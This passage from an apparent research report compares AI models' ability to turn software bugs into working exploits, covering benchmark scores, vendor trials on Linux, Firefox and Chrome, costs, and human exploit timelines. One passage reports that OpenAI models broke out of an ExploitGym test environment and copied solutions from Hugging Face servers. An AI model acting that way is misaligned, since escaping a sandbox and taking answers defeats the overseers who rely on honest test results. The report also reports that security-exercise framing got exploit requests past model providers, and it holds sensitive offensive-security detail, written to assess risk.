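Some of the difference comes from the rules. ExploitBench gave the agent the patch and three attempts. ExploitGym gave it a crash input and two hours, and tested the defended version only on the 38 bugs the agent had already exploited. The choice of bugs probably matters more. ExploitBench took its bugs from a public list of V8 exploits, so bugs like these had already proved worth an attacker's time, while many of ExploitGym's bugs came from a fuzzer.

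The 44% is therefore roughly the chance that a strong model can rebuild an exploit for a bug that experts have already picked out as promising. It is a poor guide to the average V8 crash. For a fuzzer's output, the 9% is a better guide, though it is a minimum.

Even the 18 exploits are not ready to use in an attack. Lee and Brumley did not test whether they would work on a slightly different version of V8 or with a different memory layout, and the code the exploits ran did nothing useful to an attacker. Some may still have been quite robust. For one bug, the exploits that people had published worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. It used a plan that Lee had once discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for that bug, and that they had dismissed as too complex.

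### ExploitBench scores since May

Later models beat these results within months. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

It is unclear what the 78.5% measures. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard's main figure is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model shows, and a model can score well on that without exploiting most of the bugs. A score of 100% is unambiguous, because a model can show every capability on every bug only if it ran its own code each time.

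OpenAI then built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it. The older bugs have public fixes and, in many cases, public write-ups, which may have been in Astra's training data. The new bugs may also have been harder, or some may be impossible to exploit. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the lower one is the safer estimate of what Astra could do with a V8 bug that had only just become public.

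GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that it could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. ExploitBench supplies the patch and leaves out the browser's outer sandbox, so it tests only the middle of an attack through Chrome.

### ExploitGym scores since May

ExploitGym's later scores are harder to compare because OpenAI changed how it ran the test. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported OpenAI's first scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The GPT-6 Cyber results followed in November.

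| Published | Model | ExploitGym score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Neowin |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Neowin |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | noze |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | Bot Mutiny |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Bot Mutiny |

GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled between May and June. In the original study, GPT-5.5 captured a secret by any route on 23.4% of tasks. The June score is close to that figure, so OpenAI may not have required the agent to use the intended bug. A longer time limit or better agent software could also explain the increase.

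The scores for the specialized models are also inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1% is lower than its predecessor's 39.5%, yet OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber did better on ExploitGym. By then the company was using its own new version of the test, with stricter isolation and monitoring. During an earlier ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI had found that its models broke out of the test environment and took solutions from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The June scores are not comparable with the later ones.

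The comparison between 32.1% and 48.5% is sounder, because OpenAI published the two figures together. Both probably apply to targets with at least some defenses off. In August, OpenAI called ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym partly because ExploitBench leaves more defenses on, which implies that OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer. If defenses reduce GPT-6 Cyber's successes as sharply as they did for the models in May, its score against defended targets would be far below 48.5%. But Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its exploits with defenses on than weaker models did, so a stronger model might lose less.

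OpenAI ranks ExploitBench as the harder test, which seems odd given that Astra scored 100% on it and 42.4% on ExploitGym. A single ExploitBench task may well be harder. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60–70% of its bugs can be exploited, which limits the score to that range. By that estimate, GPT-6 Cyber exploited between 69% and 81% of the exploitable bugs, assuming that OpenAI kept the original set of tasks and counted only the intended bugs.

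On the same assumptions, 48.5% is about 435 bugs. The agents in the May study exploited 239 between them, so roughly 200 of the crashes that none of them could turn into an exploit were exploitable.

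## Trials on real, current software

ExploitGym and ExploitBench use bugs that are already public, so those bugs may be in a model's training data. During 2026, AI companies and outside researchers also tested models on current software. In most of these trials, the model had to find the bug as well as exploit it, and it could not have memorized a bug that nobody had reported. The results are harder to compare than benchmark scores because each tester chose its own targets, budget and definition of success.

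### Seven thousand entry points

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash each run produces. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a full control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker decides what the program runs next.

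Each model got one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed data into a project's code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 runs, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one, and neither went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten full hijacks, each on a different, fully patched target.

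Mythos Preview therefore produced two to four times as many low-tier crashes as the older models, depending on whether the older models' tier 1 figures already include tier 2. A crash-based score would have recorded that improvement, but it would not have distinguished Mythos Preview's ten hijacks from some 600 other crashes, although the older models had achieved no hijacks.

Ten hijacks from about 600 crashes is a rate of under 2%. The model had only one run per entry point to find a bug and then exploit it, so more attempts might have produced more hijacks. But a hijack through a test entry point may not work against the finished product.

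### Good at finding, weaker at exploiting

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, in an evaluation based on OSS-Fuzz. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but scored considerably lower on developing exploits. A test that only measured whether the models could trigger crashes would therefore have given them almost equal scores.

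Anthropic says the gap is deliberate. It says that it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and that the model improved at security work as a by-product of its general abilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit bugs either. Mythos Preview may have had strong enough general abilities to learn exploitation without special training.

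Safeguards could also have lowered the score, as refusals did on ExploitGym. The public version of Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but filters block requests to generate exploits and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Organizations in Anthropic's verification program can get a less restricted version. SecurityWeek does not report whether Anthropic lifted the blocks for the evaluation.

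### Firefox 147 without its sandbox

In early 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for unknown bugs. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the model found a use-after-free bug in the JavaScript engine within 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and submitting that bug, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the program.

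The model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. All the bugs were real, but only 22, about one in five, counted as vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity.

Ben Asher and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 the bugs it had found and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. They concluded that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

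Anthropic later repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 further cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a strong building block for an exploit, but did not complete one. Both models worked on bugs in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine that Mozilla patched in Firefox 148.

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, some of which must have used the same bug, because Anthropic had reported only 112 Firefox bugs in total. A few easily exploited bugs could account for many of the successes. The results show a very large difference between the two models on the same task, but not what share of Firefox bugs Mythos Preview could exploit.

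The target was also easier than a real browser. It was a test program imitating the Firefox process that handles web pages, without the browser's process sandbox or other defenses. Ben Asher and colleagues say the full browser's defenses would have stopped Opus 4.6's two exploits. An attacker using one of Mythos Preview's 181 exploits against a real user would also have needed a way out of the sandbox.

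Mozilla has tested that second half of the attack separately. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla explains that its AI-found sandbox escapes start with the attacker already in control of the web-page process. The model may modify Firefox's source code to simulate this, as long as the modified code runs only inside the sandbox. These bugs are valuable, partly because fuzzers seldom reach them, but to use any of them, an attacker still needs a separate exploit to take control of that process.

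### Bugs that yielded no exploit

Carlini and colleagues describe several impressive discoveries of bugs that gave an attacker little or no control. One was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a media library that nearly every large video service uses. A specially made video makes FFmpeg write a few bytes past the end of a heap block and crash.

Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that whole papers discuss how to do it, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed this bug. Mythos Preview found it, along with other FFmpeg vulnerabilities, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the bug critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, though experts have been wrong about such bugs before.

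A bug in a virtual machine monitor looked more promising. These programs let one physical computer run several virtual ones, and cloud companies rely on them to keep customers apart. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but software that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses somewhere, and the bug was in code that did this. It let a malicious customer's virtual machine write outside its limits into the host's memory.

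An attacker in the cloud would want to cross that boundary. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker could easily use the bug to crash the host, which would interrupt service for other customers. But Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit. The bug might still be useful as part of a longer exploit chain.

Linux similarly resisted remote attacks. Mythos Preview found a number of bugs that let an attacker write out of bounds in kernel memory, and many of them could be triggered over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of the remote bugs, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses.

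For some bugs, a crash is all an attacker needs. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and other network equipment. The bug lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The attacker gains no control of the machine, but could crash it again each time it restarted and so bring down a company's network. This was the most serious OpenBSD bug found in about a thousand runs.

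Other developers' models have also completed most of the steps in an exploit without gaining control. In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) asked an agent running Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to use a known type confusion in Apple's macOS to gain root on the latest version. After five days, the agent could write to chosen addresses in kernel memory, read parts of that memory, and work out where the kernel was loaded. But the write that should have raised its privileges made the system unstable. This attempt would score highly on a test that gives credit for partial progress, although a real attacker would have crashed the target.

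### When a bug is worse than it looks

Anthropic hired security professionals to check Mythos Preview's findings before reporting them. Across 198 reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. The model was evidently not routinely rating trivial crashes as critical. But a severity rating is a prediction, and experts and models can make the same mistake about whether a bug is exploitable.

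A 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another operating system, could easily have misled both. It was a stack overflow in the kernel's file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues say that, from the source code alone, they might have assumed a stack canary would prevent exploitation, but FreeBSD's compiler settings left the faulty function without one. FreeBSD also did not randomize the kernel's address, so an attacker knew where to find the code needed for an exploit.

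After several hours, with no human help beyond the initial request, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a machine running the service. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same bug, but only with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues say all their zero-day exploits worked against systems with every defense enabled. That is accurate for this exploit, but the defenses that matter most against a stack overflow happened to be missing.

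In another case, a fuzzer's report understated a bug's severity. Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind Google's syzbot, had reported the Linux bug as an out-of-bounds read because the kernel's sanitizer flags the first bad access. The kernel then wrote to the same wrong location, and Mythos Preview used that write to become root. SyzScope had measured this kind of hidden severity across a thousand crashes. OpenAI found the same problem in Firefox. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than people had thought.

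Weak bugs can also become dangerous in combination. Many Linux bugs let an attacker either read or write kernel memory, but with the defenses on, neither ability alone is usually enough. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen working Linux exploits that each combined two to four bugs, for example by using one to locate the kernel's data and another to change it. All of them required an ordinary account on the machine.

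It also found memory bugs in several web browsers and combined them into exploits. With the researchers' help, one of these exploits became part of a complete chain that lets an attacker write to the operating system's kernel when a user visits a web page. A crash count would include each bug in that chain separately but wouldn't measure what they could do together.

Carlini and colleagues argue from these results that defenses that mainly make exploitation tedious will lose value against models that can work through the tedious steps quickly. They expect "hard barriers" to hold up better, and give address randomization as an example. But Mythos Preview's Linux exploit chains used information leaks to defeat address randomization, so randomization is a hard barrier only if the attacker has no such leak.

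### Exploits from published patches

Mythos Preview did much better when it could choose among known bugs. Anthropic gave it 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and asked which ones looked exploitable. The model chose 40 and tried to gain root access with each, combining it with other bugs where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

The model wrote working exploits for more than half of the 40 chosen bugs. That is over 20% of the original 100, which is a lower bound because nobody tried the other 60. Public write-ups may have helped with some exploits, and the model mentioned them in a few cases. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because they saw equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished bugs.

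In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built eight code-execution exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches (44%). It also built eight complete exploit chains from 21 patches to the Windows kernel (38%), whose source code is not public. Each chain took an ordinary user to SYSTEM, the most powerful account on a Windows machine. The similar rates suggest that the lack of public source code did not protect Windows very much, though the two targets differ in too many other ways for a precise comparison.

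Anthropic's public models also produced exploits when the company turned off their safeguards, but fewer than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic notes that an attacker would still need to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### OpenAI's Linux run

The largest trial so far also had one of the highest conversion rates. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes an automated search of the Linux kernel for privilege-escalation bugs, which let someone with an ordinary account become root. In that search, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and exploited 948. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the count at each stage.

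| Stage of the run | Count |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws analysed | 2,308 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits built | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited | 948 |

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes a search divided among three kinds of agents. Scout agents chose parts of the kernel that seemed worth searching, analyst agents looked there for suspicious logic, and triage agents tested each suspected bug in an isolated virtual machine. A reproduced bug had therefore occurred on a running system, which is much stronger evidence than a description based on reading the code. The article does not specify whether the agents had to produce a sanitizer report, a crash or some other sign of the bug.

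The 948 are distinct vulnerabilities, as *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports. OpenAI reached that number by comparing variants of the 1,169 exploits and the fixes they would require. It is less clear whether OpenAI removed duplicates from the 1,724 in the same way.

If all 1,724 are distinct, the conversion rate is 55%. If they contain duplicates at the same rate as the exploits did, they represent about 1,400 different bugs, and the rate rises to about 68%. The model would then have failed to exploit about 450 of the bugs it reproduced, instead of 776. In both cases, the model got root with most of the bugs it reproduced.

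The agents also built 291 proofs that a bug could leak information, so some bugs outside the 948 could still contribute to an attack.

OpenAI ran the tests on a standard Linux distribution with its security protections enabled and did not deliberately weaken it. The protections included kernel address randomization and the processor's SMEP defense, according to Leong. This makes the result much stronger than the early FUZE results, which researchers got with address randomization off. Using a standard distribution also removes the main objection to syzbot crashes, which is that many never occur on the systems people use.

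In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 distinct vulnerabilities with the same research setup. In October, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many, even though Linux developers had been fixing bugs for three months. OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much on the October run, so the increase is not entirely due to a better model. Per dollar, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about 2.4 times as many vulnerabilities.

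In a sample of the exploits, OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that the outside specialists it consulted did not know. An estimate of exploitability based on known techniques would have missed bugs that could be exploited only with these new ones.

People still had to review the reports and proposed patches before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. By the end of the ten-day run and analysis, 61 vulnerabilities had been fixed in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299. Many of the rest presumably remained zero-days, which an attacker with a similar model might also find.

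A week later, Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported a smaller project on the same kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports from an AI-assisted search, 33 of which received CVE numbers. The lab demonstrated root exploits for eight of the reports (14%), but more of the bugs may be exploitable. Developers had merged 38 fixes, which suggests that most of the reports were useful to them whether or not anyone had built an exploit.

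### Attacking Firefox through its own fixes

Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber were available only to selected users, but anyone can download GLM 5.3. Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3 on the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports successful attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26.

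Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these changes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them. GLM 5.3 received the current Firefox version, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then had to recognize the security fixes among the other changes and plan the attack without further help.

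The goal was a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker. The visitor only has to load the page. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. This test was more realistic than the Firefox 147 trial because the model had to overcome protections that the earlier trial had removed.

GLM 5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest took 12. In one attempt, it used a published fix to gain the ability to read and change memory inside Firefox. The browser's defenses still blocked its access to the file, so the model had to add several more stages. A crash input for the original bug would have come near the start of this work.

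All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a bug from a published fix with a separate, unpublished vulnerability. Because more than one attack used this second vulnerability, the results are not fully independent tests of whether a fix can be turned into an attack. Mozilla fixed the second vulnerability in Firefox 159 after Epoch reported it, and Ament and colleagues expect this to make further attacks of this kind harder.

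Epoch also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome using the same model, but they failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger downloadable model might succeed. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the six Firefox successes to other major browsers.

None of the companies that provided access to GLM 5.3 refused the requests, which described the work as a security exercise. Epoch's actions otherwise looked like those of a real attacker, so an attacker could probably have used the same services. Barry estimates that downloadable models are six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so restricting the strongest models may delay attackers only by about that long.

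### What an exploit cost

The published costs per exploit fall within a fairly narrow range, but they cover different work.

| Trial | Model | Cost per success | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About $2,000 | Exploiting bugs already found, including failures |
| Linux, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $3,100 | Full run, including the search for bugs |
| Linux, October 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | $1,279 | Finding, testing, exploiting and patching bugs |
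| Six Firefox releases | GLM 5.3 | About $1,000 | Attack on one release after setup |
| Chrome | GLM 5.3 | No success for about $100,000 | Attempted attacks |

Costs on the known-bug benchmarks were similar or lower, ranging from about $260 for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym to $1,400 for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The Linux figure of $1,279 is more informative because it includes the cost of finding the bugs and of unsuccessful work.

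Preparation can cost far more than the attack itself. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That averages at least $17,000 for each of the six releases. An attacker repeating the work could skip some of Epoch's experiments, but would still need some preparation before reaching the $1,000 price.

The cost of a successful run can also mislead. The run that found the OpenBSD crash cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues could not know in advance which of about a thousand runs would find it, and the whole search cost nearly $20,000. Their most complex published Linux exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, but they chose to publish it because it showed the model's abilities well, so its cost may not be typical.

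These figures are mostly computing costs and exclude the salaries of the people who set up the trials and checked the results.

### Why the conversion rates differ

The trials that report a number of bugs, crashes or attempts give rates from about 1% to more than half.

| Trial | Model or system | Starting point | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Several hundred attempts | 2 | About 1% or less |
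| OSS-Fuzz | Claude Mythos Preview | About 600 crashes | 10 | Under 2% |
| Microsoft's Linux reports | Microsoft's MDASH | 59 reports | 8 | 14% |
| Windows kernel patches | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 patches | 8 | 38% |
| Firefox patches | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 patches | 8 | 44% |
| Linux n-days | Claude Mythos Preview | 40 chosen bugs | More than 20 | Over 50% |
| OpenAI's Linux run | GPT-6 Cyber | 1,724 reproduced bugs | 948 | 55% |

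Much of the variation comes from how the bugs were selected. Mythos Preview, for example, has results near both ends of the table. The OSS-Fuzz test counted every crash, however shallow the bug. A security patch, by contrast, usually exists because a developer has decided that the bug matters. In the Linux n-day test, the model also removed 60 of the 100 bugs before it started writing exploits. OpenAI's scouts also narrowed the selection by directing the search towards valuable parts of the kernel, which is one reason not to apply the 55% figure to an ordinary fuzzer's output.

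An attacker can be even more selective. Epoch's model needed only one successful chain for each Firefox release, and it could choose from all the fixes waiting to ship. It succeeded on all six releases, which would be possible even if it could turn only a small share of the individual fixes into exploits. The success rate per release matters more to a browser user, since one working chain is enough to steal the file.

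Success also depends on the target. Mythos Preview gained root access from an ordinary Linux account many times but never exploited Linux over a network. A program already running on the machine can make many kinds of request to the kernel and observe the results, while a remote attacker has fewer ways to influence the kernel's memory. The FreeBSD bug was exploited over a network partly because two common defenses were absent. Removing Firefox's sandbox likewise made the browser easier to exploit, but made the resulting exploits less useful to an attacker.

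More effort gives a model more chances to find a usable bug and recover from mistakes. The OSS-Fuzz test allowed one run per entry point, whereas GLM 5.3 could work on a Firefox release for two days. But the failed attacks on Chrome and on remote Linux bugs also involved a lot of effort, so more effort does not reliably overcome a difficult target.

The effect of the model itself is clearest in the Firefox 147 test, where Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview attempted the same task. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, while low-tier crashes on OSS-Fuzz rose two- to fourfold between the two models. The published Opus 4.6 results made the Firefox bugs look almost harmless, and Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results only a month later.

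## Time, money and reliability in human exploit development

Once its test environment was ready, Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on each successful attack on a Firefox release. Whether that is cheap depends on what people would have spent on the same work. Exploit developers rarely publish their hours, so the best evidence comes from one unusual set of records and from the prices software companies offer.

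### A median of 22 days

RAND, a US research organization, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group that developed them for private use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) calls this group BUSBY. The records cover 2002 to 2016 and, for 159 exploits, include both when a researcher found the bug and when the group had a fully functioning exploit.

The median time between those dates was 22 days. The group finished 31% of the exploits within a week and 71% within a month. Only 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955.

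Most of these exploits were probably closer to weaponized than the ones that count as successes on ExploitGym. Exploits at this level have customers, who may want them to work on several versions of a program. Ablon and Bogart list that demand as one reason development takes a long time.

The 22 days are only a rough guide to labour, because they are calendar days. A researcher might put a difficult bug aside for months until a customer asked for it, so some exploits took less work than their dates suggest. But the records leave out time spent on bugs that never became exploits. Someone who started from a random crash would need more than 22 days per exploit on average, because many attempts would fail.

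The figure also excludes the search for the bug. People in the business told Ablon and Bogart that finding a vulnerability generally takes longer than exploiting it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, by contrast, finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. The results may be compatible, because BUSBY's records concern bugs worth exploiting, while Opus 4.6 got credit for any real bug. Models may also have become good at searching code before they became good at writing exploits.

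Ablon and Bogart suggest that BUSBY worked quickly partly because its researchers kept returning to the same kinds of target. An iPhone expert, for example, already has primitives to build on when a new bug is found. Beginners have none, so an AI system that supplied this experience could save them much more than 22 days.

All the data came from a single source, BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold, but they warn against generalizing to other kinds of collection. BUSBY also withheld some of its most recent exploits, from 2014 onwards, because they were too sensitive. The programs in the sample lacked defenses that browsers have gained since 2016.

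A complete attack on a modern browser takes people much longer. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software security, built one for Chrome in 2026. Its account, *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), estimates that before language models, a full Chrome chain took a team of four about six to nine months, or 24 to 36 months of one person's time. That includes finding several bugs and making them work together, whereas BUSBY's times start after a bug has been found. The estimate is based on experience rather than measurement, and XBOW has a commercial interest in making work without AI look slow.

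### What Google pays for a crash and for an exploit

Google's reward program for Chrome sets separate prices for several steps between a crash and control. The table gives the maximum awards in the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of March 2025.

| Where the bug is | Basic crash report | Controlled write | Working exploit | Exploit ÷ crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-page process, inside the sandbox | $7,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | 7.9 |
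| Privileged process, such as graphics or networking | $10,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 | 8.5 |
| Process outside the sandbox | $25,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 | 10 |

A controlled write means that the attacker chooses both what to write and where. In the web-page process, showing one accounted for $43,000 of the $48,000 difference in reward between a crash and an exploit. Google evidently thought that someone who had done this had completed most of the important work. The remaining step, from a controlled write to running code, added $5,000 in that process and $160,000 outside the sandbox.

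Even a basic report required more evidence than a sanitizer-based score does. The researcher had to show that the memory error could occur in Chrome itself. A crash dump alone was not enough, and a crash that occurred only through a fuzzing harness would not have qualified.

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in spring 2026 Google cut the base reward for a memory-safety bug to $500, with higher payments for bugs that were easier to reach or exploit. The award for a full Chrome exploit chain remained at up to $250,000. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google raised the base reward to $2,000 in October.

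| Schedule | Basic report | Top exploit award | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $25,000 | $250,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Spring 2026 | $500 | $250,000 | 500 to 1 |
| October 2026 | $2,000 | $250,000 | 125 to 1 |

The last row assumes that Google did not change the full-chain award in October. The 2026 ratios also compare one bug with a chain of several. XBOW's chain used three bugs. Three basic reports would earn $6,000 at the October rate, which lowers the ratio to about 42 to 1.

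It is fairer to compare the prices of a crash and a controlled write in the same part of Chrome. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) lists October rates of $4,000 for a crash and up to $20,000 for a controlled write in the browser, graphics and network processes, a ratio of 5 to 1. In March 2025 the ratio was 3.6 to 1 outside the sandbox and 7 to 1 in the privileged processes. By October both prices had fallen steeply, but the ratio had changed much less.

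Google's v8CTF contest comes closest to paying for exploit development alone. Lee and Brumley explain that it offers $10,000 to the first researcher who exploits a given bug in the deployed version of V8, even if someone else found the bug and Google has already fixed it (an n-day). The prize is 2.5 times the flat $4,000 that Google now pays for reporting a logic bug in V8, and five times the basic reward for memory corruption. It is also well above Mythos Preview's computing cost of $1,400 per exploited bug on ExploitBench, although that test used bugs people had already exploited.

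Google's Android program also pays more for persistent access, meaning access that survives a restart. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $750,000 for an attack on the Pixel phones' security chip that requires no action by the user, or $1.5 million if the attack also gives persistent access. For Linux kernel bugs, the program now focuses on components that Google maintains, unless the researcher can prove that the bug is exploitable on Android or Google's devices. Most kernel crashes that fuzzers report come without such proof.

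### Why prices are a poor measure of effort

Within about a year and a half, the ratio for Chrome rose from 10 to 500 and then fell to 125. The difficulty of exploiting a bug relative to finding one cannot have changed that much in that time. Google changed its prices because it was receiving a large number of AI-assisted reports and because its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it no longer needed to pay much for long write-ups. Even with lower prices per bug, it expected to pay out more in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025.

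Google paid XBOW $250,000 for an exploit chain that XBOW says it built in six days. If a team of four had spent six to nine months on the same chain, the award would have come to between $7,000 and $10,400 per person-month, before other costs. The team would also have taken roughly 30 to 45 times as long. The reduction in human labour is harder to calculate, because XBOW ran many agents in parallel and its staff had already spent two months on an earlier submission.

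Exploits sold privately can cost far more than the labour that went into them. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of a zero-day exploit's price reflects its value to the buyer and the shortage of alternatives. Their example is the FBI, which reportedly paid about $1 million for a technique to unlock an iPhone. The FBI urgently needed to get into that particular phone, which probably raised the price. The price of an exploit may also cover test equipment, work that produced nothing, or updates when the target software changes.

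A bounty therefore reflects what a company wants more than how long the work takes, so a payout ratio of 125 to 1 does not imply 125 times as many hours. Google pays several times more for a demonstrated primitive than for a crash, which fits the evidence that crashes are plentiful and only some are useful.

### When an exploit works only some of the time

Reliability problems caused the longest delays in RAND's records. The two slowest exploits took about 2 and 2.5 years to develop. Both attacked Windows remotely through heap overflows, and the developers had trouble making them reliable. One kept working in the lab but not in the wild. A benchmark that stops at the first success would have counted that exploit as finished long before BUSBY did.

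Exploits of this kind need a favourable heap layout, which other activity in the program can disturb. If the wrong object lies next to the faulty block, the write damages that object instead. The program may then crash at once, or a little later when it uses the damaged data. A failed kernel exploit can crash the whole machine. When the machine restarts, address randomization moves the code again, so anything the attacker had learned about the memory layout is out of date.

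A crash can also cause the attacker to lose the exploit itself. Many programs send crash reports to their makers, and an alert defender may investigate an unexplained failure. If the bug was a zero-day, this is a serious loss, because one failed attempt could expose an exploit that might otherwise have worked for years. Ablon and Bogart estimate that BUSBY's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider found and disclosed the vulnerability, though a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

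Reliability is even harder to achieve in exploit chains, because every stage has to work. If each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chain succeeds only 66% of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would have to work more than 97% of the time.

Google's 2025 reward rules for Chrome also paid less for bugs that were harder to exploit. A memory error outside the sandbox could earn up to $25,000 as a basic report. The award fell to between $5,000 and $10,000 if the attacker had to win a race condition, and to at most $4,000 if there was another obstacle as well. The top award required an exploit that an attacker could use "easily, actively, and reliably" against Chrome users.

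AI benchmarks measure reliability less strictly. ExploitBench makes each submission pass three rounds in a row, but an agent may submit as often as it likes and keeps credit for any capability it has shown once, even if a later submission fails to reproduce it. Lee and Brumley chose this rule so that agents could develop primitives separately before combining them. But an exploit that works half the time will pass all three rounds in about one submission out of eight, which gives it about a 74% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. An attacker using the same exploit on ten machines would expect it to fail on about five of them and crash them.

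An attacker who already has an account on a machine may be able to try again after a restart, so a low success rate may matter less to them than to an attacker from outside.

### Browser sandboxes in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two companies reported that they had used AI to build attacks that got out of Chrome's sandbox.

XBOW's chain went from a bug in V8's compiler to one in an image decoder and then to a memory error in Chrome's crash-reporting component, which let a web page in the beta version of Chrome run a program outside the sandbox. Dolan-Gavitt explains that XBOW divided the work into parallel campaigns with narrower goals instead of asking a single agent to build the whole exploit. People therefore still contributed by deciding how to divide the problem. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the chain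 ran code on Windows and that Google has fixed all three bugs.

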